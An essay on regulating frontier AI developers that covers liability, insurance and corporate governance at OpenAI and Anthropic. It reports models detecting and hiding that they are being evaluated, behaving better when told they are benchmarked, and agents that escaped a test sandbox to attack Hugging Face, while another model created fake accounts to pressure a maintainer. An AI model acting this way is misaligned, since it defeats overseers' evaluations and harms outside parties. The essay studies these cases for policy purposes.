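Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test. AI models increasingly do this without anyone building it in.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

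Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A tester who only read what the models wrote would therefore have thought that evaluation awareness was falling when it had risen.

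A model's recognising a test matters to a regulator only if it changes the result, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

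*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempted it to take an improper shortcut, the model did so 34% of the time. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. If a regulator's limit were 10%, the model would pass with that line and fail without it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

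In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they tested handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it the wrong purpose made them worse.

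A regulator therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming every model behaves, say, 20% better in tests. The error varies between models and may depend on what each model infers the test is about.

The developer need not intend any of this. A capable model may detect that a scenario is artificial, and training on scenarios that resemble tests may teach it to behave well mainly in those. A ban modelled on the one for defeat devices would miss this because it would cover only deliberate circumvention. A developer could still benefit from the problem by making little effort to fix it, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish that from an honest failure.

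The closest equivalent to road-testing a car is checking how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, along with simulated deployments and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A drafter could require such results as well as test scores. But the developer controls most of the data, and monitoring real use can reveal a dangerous tendency only after the model is working on real systems.

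### Why a clean record proves little

Catastrophes are too rare for a clean record to prove much, so waiting to see whether one happens is a poor substitute for testing.

Suppose five developers each operate for four years without a catastrophe, a total of 20 developer-years. If each developer has the same annual risk *p*, and each year is independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^20. A statistician can estimate the highest risk that fits this record reasonably well by finding the value of *p* that would produce it only 5% of the time.

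(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the record alone can't rule out a risk of up to about 14% a year for each developer (the 95% upper bound), though the true risk could be far lower.

| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Time needed with five developers | 95% upper bound on annual risk per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 years | 13.9% |
| 60 | 12 years | 4.9% |
| 300 | 60 years | 1.0% |
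| 3,000 | 600 years | 0.1% |

Even if each developer had a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years. With five developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year would be 23%.

The real position is probably worse, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. Four safe years with weaker models are little evidence that next year's model will be safe. Developers also share methods and sometimes make the same mistakes, so the records of five developers aren't fully independent.

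Common harms don't have this problem. If people report 1,000 cases of AI-assisted fraud one year and 700 the next, the drop is unlikely to be chance, though the regulator would still have to check that people hadn't stopped reporting cases.

### Near misses and the reasons to hide them

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can reveal a problem sooner. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm followed, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the case as serious and looks for its causes.

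In another case, UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Neither case was a catastrophe, but in both a model acted against people or systems outside its task.

Near misses stop being useful if reporting them is costly. Suppose a regulator fines companies $1 million for each near miss they report. Company A has 50 in a year and monitors its models well enough to find 45. Company B has 200 but monitors badly and finds 20. A pays $45 million and B pays $20 million, so B pays less despite being more dangerous and less careful. A could also cut its fine by monitoring less.

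The regulator can reverse that incentive by charging nothing for a prompt, honest report and $10 million for each incident that someone else uncovers. Similarly, pilots in the US can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported in time. For AI, this approach works only if someone else has a reasonable chance of finding incidents the company doesn't report. That is more likely for an attack on another company than for one that stays inside the developer's own network.

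Counts of near misses also have limits that better reporting can't fix. UK AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cheating attempts, so its figures are a lower bound. The worst failures might also come without warning, because a model that hid its behaviour well would produce few recorded near misses, and a terrorist might need to succeed only once.

### Who pays when the damage exceeds the company's assets

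Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, which makes strict liability the purest outcome-based obligation. It gives the company a reason to reduce risk by any method that costs less than the harm it prevents, but only if the company can pay for the harm it causes.

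*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent harm they couldn't fully pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 1% annual chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would eliminate the risk, preventing an expected $5 billion of damage a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $500 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

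| Who covers the damage | Expected annual cost of going without the safeguard | Does the $1 billion safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays in full | 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion | Yes |
| The company pays until it is bankrupt | 1% × $50 billion = $500 million | No |
| The company must carry $200 billion of insurance | A premium of at least $2 billion | Yes, if the insurer drops the premium when the company adopts it |

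Society would gain $5 billion a year from a $1 billion safeguard, yet the company would lose money by adopting it. Raising the legal damages from $500 billion to $1 trillion wouldn't help, because the company would still have only $50 billion to lose. And no payment is adequate if the damage includes thousands of deaths.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive. An insurer that stands to lose $200 billion has good reason to inspect the company, demand safeguards and charge more for dangerous work. But it has to estimate the same rare risk that the regulator can't measure. The fair annual premium for $200 billion of cover would be $200 million if the annual risk were 0.1%, and $28 billion if it were 14%. An insurer that can't tell which risk it faces may refuse to offer cover, or may charge every developer a similar price, which removes the reward for being safer.

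Two proposals try to deal with this differently. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for some advanced AI work, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been disasters. Suppose an accident causes $2 million of damage, and one in 1,000 accidents like it would cause $500 billion. A court could add $500 million in punitive damages (1/1,000 × $500 billion) to the compensation. The company would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, while it still had the money.

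But the court would need evidence for that one in 1,000, and there may be very little. US courts also rarely allow punitive damages of more than ten times the compensation, which here would mean $20 million rather than $500 million. Larger awards for near disasters would also give companies more reason to hide them.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a model for AI liability. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, and the law caps their total liability. Trout proposes that frontier AI developers likewise face strict but limited liability and be required to carry insurance. He expects insurers to monitor developers and push for better safety practices.

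The cap makes it easier to find insurance, but somebody else has to bear any loss above it. Nuclear plants are also more standardised than frontier models and change more slowly, so an insurer can learn more from inspecting one. Compulsory insurance looks more promising for losses that insurers can price than for the largest catastrophes.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one. It turned off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a flaw in the environment and reached the internet.

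The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, carrying out more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general. The letter, which relied on public reports, said the agents were trying to steal an answer key. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

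The models in this case were being tested, and one was unreleased, so a duty triggered by release might not have applied to the attack. An outcome-based duty not to break into other people's computers would have applied, whatever OpenAI called the activity. The victim could also measure the outcome, which OpenAI had failed to notice.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad and much older areas of law. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it secured and monitored its tests. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the public. The nuisance claim is closer to an outcome duty, although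 a court would still have to judge whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable.

The complaint does not mention SB 53 in its list of statutes or its introduction. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can use the unfair competition law against conduct that breaks other laws. The introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which sounds close to a breach of SB 53, but presents this as evidence that the company's public assurances were misleading.

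The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public log lists only 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If both figures count incidents the same way, OpenAI left at least 52 out of the log. But a company could reasonably publish only the more serious cases or group several together. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders can't yet check which explanation is right.

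OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

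His first point is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, and it may mean that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents completely. But if every lab knew of the problem, it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI could have avoided this harm without solving the general problem, by delaying the tests until it had a secure environment.

California Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up the profits it made from those practices. His office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on the claims as of early December.

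### Which AI harms suit an outcome duty

The answer differs by harm, because some are easy to notice and pay for while others are neither.

| Harm | Can someone measure it? | In time? | Can the company pay? | Suited to an outcome duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into another company's systems | Often, because the victim may notice | Usually, though nobody can recall stolen data | Usually | Yes |
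| A model gives customers bad financial advice | Yes, across many cases | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Only if the developer detects the theft | No, the thief keeps a copy | Perhaps not | Only as a supplement |
| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | Perhaps after an attack, if investigators can trace the help | No | No | No |
| A developer permanently loses control of a highly capable model | Perhaps too late | No | No | No |

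For break-ins and other limited harms, a drafter can make the developer strictly liable, whether the model was in training, in testing or on sale. The White House Accord's pledge to prevent hacking by models is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to compensation. A legal duty would give them that right, and compulsory insurance could ensure that smaller developers could pay.

For the worst harms, the law can still make the company liable, since the prospect of bankruptcy may deter it to some extent. But the law has to rely mainly on duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as securing testing environments and limiting who can access a model's weights. These duties reintroduce the risk of literal compliance, but that risk is worth accepting when the alternative is to wait for a catastrophe.

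A company can also easily evade an outcome-based duty by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, so that a successful lawsuit recovers very little. California named both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. A drafter can address this evasion in advance by making the parent company liable for what its subsidiaries' models do.

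## Place duties on the company's structure

A law that makes a parent company liable for its subsidiaries places a duty on structure, because it determines who is covered before anyone examines their conduct. Structure includes coverage, decision rights and personal responsibility, as well as pay and ownership, which can reward speed or caution.

These duties should appeal to a drafter who worries about substitutes, because a company can rename a model or postpone a release in an afternoon but takes much longer to change its owners or board. However, it can set up a safety committee almost as easily as it can write a policy, and the committee may change nothing.

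### Regulate the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

Their case against regulating models starts with training-compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training is also getting harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate training data, to run training that fails, and to keep a model learning after release, and a company could design its training around each decision.

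Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a highly capable agent lacks knowledge of biological weapons but can get it from a weaker model.

Regulating uses has a different problem, because the duties can fall on businesses that have no control over how a model is trained. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have applied to a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. If that algorithm's model had learned during training to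 deceive people, the business could not have fixed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a trigger based on spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a training threshold. California's SB 53 is similar to the combined version because its main duties apply to companies that exceed both a training threshold and a revenue threshold.

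The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split the company. A developer that spends $1.5 billion could divide the work among three affiliates that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the tests for common control in banking law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to spot. But orphan subsidiaries worked in Britain in the 1980s even though accountants easily spotted them, because the statute defined control too narrowly. It would be safer for the law to define common control broadly and add up the spending of every entity that meets the definition.

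A company could also relabel research as product engineering. That might help a company slightly over the threshold, but it would hardly help the leaders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, which are nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If only a tenth of that went on research and development, the company would still spend about seven times the threshold.

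The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would need special oversight anyway, because new risks are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to have an entity-based law, but it leaves a gap, because a cheap model two years behind the leaders might still be dangerous if misused.

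### Why public release is a poor trigger

A duty triggered by public release doesn't cover internal use. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, write its successor or monitor the company's own security. Before any customer uses it, a misaligned model could compromise later models and the systems meant to detect the misalignment.

A release trigger also places the lightest duty on a company that does not release its best models. If a developer trains four models in a year and sells one, it has to file only one report, even if the other three are more capable. If it suspends releases, as Anthropic did in November 2026, a law that relied only on this trigger would require no new reports.

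A new release is also hard to define, because developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new tools. A strict definition would require a report for every minor adjustment, while a loose one could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the company called it.

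| What the company does | Duty triggered by release | Regular duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a new model | Applies | Applies |
| Lets engineers use an unreleased model for eight months | Doesn't apply | Applies at the next report, or earlier if this was a major decision |
| Gives a released model control of its servers | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if this was a major decision |
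| Stops releasing models but keeps training them | Doesn't apply | Applies |

If regular reports are due every three months, a model that is ready the day after one report could be in use for almost three months before the next. The duty to disclose major decisions is supposed to prevent that delay, but the company judges which decisions are major. A drafter can remove some of that discretion by stating that any internal use beyond a short list of named testers counts as major.

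### Make named people answerable

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The regime works in three steps for senior managers.

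1. A regulator approves each person before they take a senior role.
2. The firm gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. Banks and other larger firms also keep a map showing who is responsible for what, so that nothing falls between two people.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

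The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm. Firms must certify every year that these people are fit for their jobs.

Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, surveyed firms for its 2020 *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, and about 95% said the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms have a reason to please their regulator, and a survey can't show whether they took fewer bad risks.

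Regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to identify a whistleblower. The same year, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main supplier properly. His fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's and came five years after the failure, but the regulator was able to connect a technical failure to one person's job.

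An AI law could require a similar map, with one executive accountable for internal use of untested models, another for the security of model weights, and a third for how the company interprets its own safety framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the third executive would have had to defend OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous table as reasonable.

British regulators can keep an unsuitable person out of a senior job in finance, while no AI regulator has a comparable power. "Reasonable steps" is also a clearer standard in an industry with decades of accepted practice. Without such practice, executives might protect themselves by commissioning memos, or give the responsibility to a compliance officer who has no power to refuse anything. A drafter can address the problem of the powerless compliance officer by requiring that the person responsible for an activity have the authority to stop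 it.

### Change the corporate form itself

The UK has also regulated the structure of banking groups. Since January 2019, the largest have had to put ordinary people's deposits in a separate company that can't do most kinds of investment banking. This "ring-fenced" bank has its own capital and board. If the group's traders lose a lot of money, the ring-fenced bank should survive, and regulators don't have to foresee which trades will go wrong.

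The duty originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, mostly from individuals and small businesses. Goldman Sachs's British savings business stopped accepting new customers in June 2020 as its deposits approached that figure. This was lawful and open, but it shows that companies adjust their behavior to entity thresholds too.

An independent panel led by Keith Skeoch reviewed the regime for the government in 2022. It found that newer rules for winding up failing banks might make much of the benefit of ring-fencing redundant, and recommended exempting banks that did little investment banking. In March 2023 the government relaxed the rules so that HSBC could rescue the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank over a weekend. In 2025 it adopted an exemption like the one the panel had recommended and raised the threshold for ring-fencing to £35 billion. No large ring-fenced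 bank has come close to failing, so the protection is largely untested.

Ring-fencing is harder to apply to AI than personal responsibility is. Taking deposits and trading securities are separate businesses, but a developer may use the same model as a product, a research assistant and a tool for building the next model. A law could more easily require a company to separate the computers that run untested models from its other systems, and to put different people in charge of access to each.

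### Require a process for managing risk

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when it makes sense to require a company to plan how it will control its own risks. If companies are similar, a regulator can tell them all which methods to use, and if it can measure results easily, it can regulate those instead. Planning duties are most useful when companies differ and results are hard to measure, because the companies know more than the regulator about where their risks lie. Frontier AI fits that description well.

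But companies also have to plan seriously. They might do so if the plans serve their interests. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the plans and check whether companies follow them, which can be nearly as demanding as regulating the risk directly.

Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested the idea on toxic chemicals. Fourteen US states had passed laws that made factories examine how they used these chemicals and plan how to use less, generally without forcing them to carry out the plans. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes in pollution at plants covered by such a law with changes at other plants. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years.

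The plants reported their own releases, and states that passed these laws may have differed from other states in ways the comparison did not account for. Even so, the result is much better than the one for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. A legal duty to plan may achieve more than a voluntary code, though the two studies differ in other respects.

The estimate probably makes planning look more promising than it would be for AI. A factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so an honest plan could save it money. An AI company that planned honestly might delay a frontier model by three months and lose customers to a competitor. The six-year limit matters too, since factories may have made the easy improvements first and then run out.

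### When the structure is only for show

The main objection to all of these duties is that a company can build the structure and carry on as before. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec looked at US laws that reduce or eliminate a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance system. She found little evidence that codes of conduct and compliance programmes reduced misconduct, and growing evidence that they did not.

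Her explanation is that the visible signs of a good system are easy to copy, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a convincing imitation and receive the same leniency as a company that is trying to comply. Honest companies have to add expensive programmes that may achieve nothing, because having less than their competitors would look bad in court. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do want to prevent violations, but objects that courts and regulators can't tell which ones do.

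Edelman (1992) traced a similar process in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, using a survey of 346 American organisations. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work without saying clearly what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law but left managers a lot of freedom. This is symbolic compliance, in which organisations set up offices, policies or committees that signal compliance without changing conduct.

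Over time, such structures can change what the law demands. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on civil rights from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely to treat a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as evidence that the employer had complied, often without asking whether it worked. The same could happen with AI. If every developer sets up a safety committee, courts could come to see having one as normal good practice, and then accept it as proof of reasonable care.

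This is a powerful objection, but it doesn't show that all structures are useless. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see what increased the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity had the least effect. Measures that made particular people responsible for progress, such as a dedicated staff member or a committee, had the broadest effects and made the other programmes work better. Workplace diversity is far from AI safety, and employers chose their own programmes, so this is only moderate evidence that responsibility matters more than instruction.

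Four tests can help a drafter distinguish an effective structure from a symbolic one:

- **Veto.** Can the body stop a project itself, including one inside the company?
- **Information.** Does it see the evidence in time, and can it understand it?
- **Independence.** Can the people it is supposed to restrain appoint, remove or enrich its members?
- **Consequences.** What happens to managers who ignore it, and what does it cost the company to obey?

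Failing one test can make the others irrelevant. For example, a committee with an absolute veto can't use it on a model it doesn't know about.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic set up

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns 26% of it. To persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow the change, OpenAI gave them a set of undertakings. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main ones in the agreement with California. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own thresholds. On safety and security,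 the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divided power differently when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Who holds the shares | What they can vote on | Do these shares earn money? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Four of the seven directors | No |
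| A company owned by the seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| Public investors, and the founders' ordinary shares (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | No |

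Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust as an independent body of five people who had no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority.

### The two companies against the four tests

OpenAI has the stronger veto, because its committee can stop a release directly. But the committee's explicit power covers only releases, so it has the same weakness as a duty triggered by release. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped OpenAI from running the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the committee also acts only after the chief executive, or someone he designates, has decided whether a model is safe enough to release.

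*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's filing, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that even the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. To stop a release against management's wishes, the trust might have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule management, and by then the company's engineers could have been using the model for weeks.

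On **information**, the difference is mostly in expertise. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs OpenAI's committee, and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano also observes meetings of the company's board without a vote. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it brought together experts in AI and ethics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees at the time of the filing: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are accomplished, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has a point when he calls the trust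 a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees would depend heavily on others to tell them that a model was dangerous.

Neither company's independence is complete. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, though not Kolter or Christiano, also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control. The foundation has a 26% stake in the company, so it gets richer when the company grows. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

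Anthropic's trustees don't have that conflict, and they choose their own successors by majority vote. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the trust doesn't fully control its majority on the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one of the trust's four directors, or that director's removal without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote. That leaves three directors whom the trust chooses freely, three whom the founders' votes can elect, and one whose seat may depend on employees. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

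Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The trust's control therefore allows an executive to help contest the trust's choice.

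A vacant board seat can matter as much as a disputed one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board a few weeks before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but until then, the person it might need to restrain had the deciding vote.

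OpenAI's history is the best evidence on **consequences**. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto. But the board had clear legal authority, and its decision was still reversed. Anthropic's arrangement gives employees a formal vote in some disputes, and many of them might lose money if the company slowed down.

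Under the 2025 undertakings, an attorney general can act if OpenAI ignores its committee, a protection the old board lacked. This helps the committee if it decides to use its veto, but does much less if the committee never tries to.

Obeying a safety body also costs money, and how much depends largely on a company's ownership and finance. Anthropic's share structure removes one source of pressure, because investors who want faster releases can't outvote the founders, but others remain. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the price on 20 November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but each would still have more than $4 billion that depends on the company's success. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets,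 and Zinner describes payments from the chipmaker AMD that depend on Anthropic deploying its chips. These terms reward speed, although nobody has shown that a supplier used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, more than enough to cover its contractual commitments due in the first year. It could therefore afford to pause for a while, and would have a weaker commercial excuse for refusing than a company short of cash. A drafter could go further and require developers to defer part of executives' pay and cancel it if those executives concealed a safety problem.

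### Who can change the structure

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework when it likes, but it made the undertakings in an agreement with the state of California, which it can't change alone. It also has to notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. A later attorney general might still agree to weaker terms or not enforce the current ones.

It has always been harder to determine who can change Anthropic's structure. An early critique, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that the company hadn't published the details. By October 2026, loops could find no such override in the company's charter. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes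 of shareholders. But the trust agreement still wasn't public, and loops presumed it contained some way for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

The structure changed a lot within that year. In February, the trust gained separate rights to elect four directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. The founders' new share took effect with the public offering. Further changes would need agreement from several parties. The trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their holding company. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders will still need time to change the board.

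Anthropic's rules therefore cover who chooses directors in more detail than who decides whether a dangerous model may run. A law could fill that gap without copying either company. It could require every large developer to name a body that can stop internal use as well as release, and to send that body the test results before either begins. It could also bar managers from removing the body's members and require the company to notify the regulator within a few days whenever managers override an objection.

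## Decide who checks the company and who pays them

A safety committee that can stop a model still depends on someone to tell it whether the test results are sound. If the company's own staff do that, the committee relies on the people it is supposed to restrain. An outside auditor can help, but not much if the company can replace one it dislikes. The choice of who checks the company is therefore as much a part of its structure as the choice of directors.

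Auditors can disagree about what the duty to test every model "before release" means. If engineers spent eight months working with an untested model, an auditor who thinks "release" includes internal use will report a breach, while one who thinks it means a public launch will report that the company complied. The company can hire the auditor with the narrower reading without asking anyone to lie, and other auditors will notice which reading gets them hired.

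### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when researchers changed how auditors there were hired and paid.

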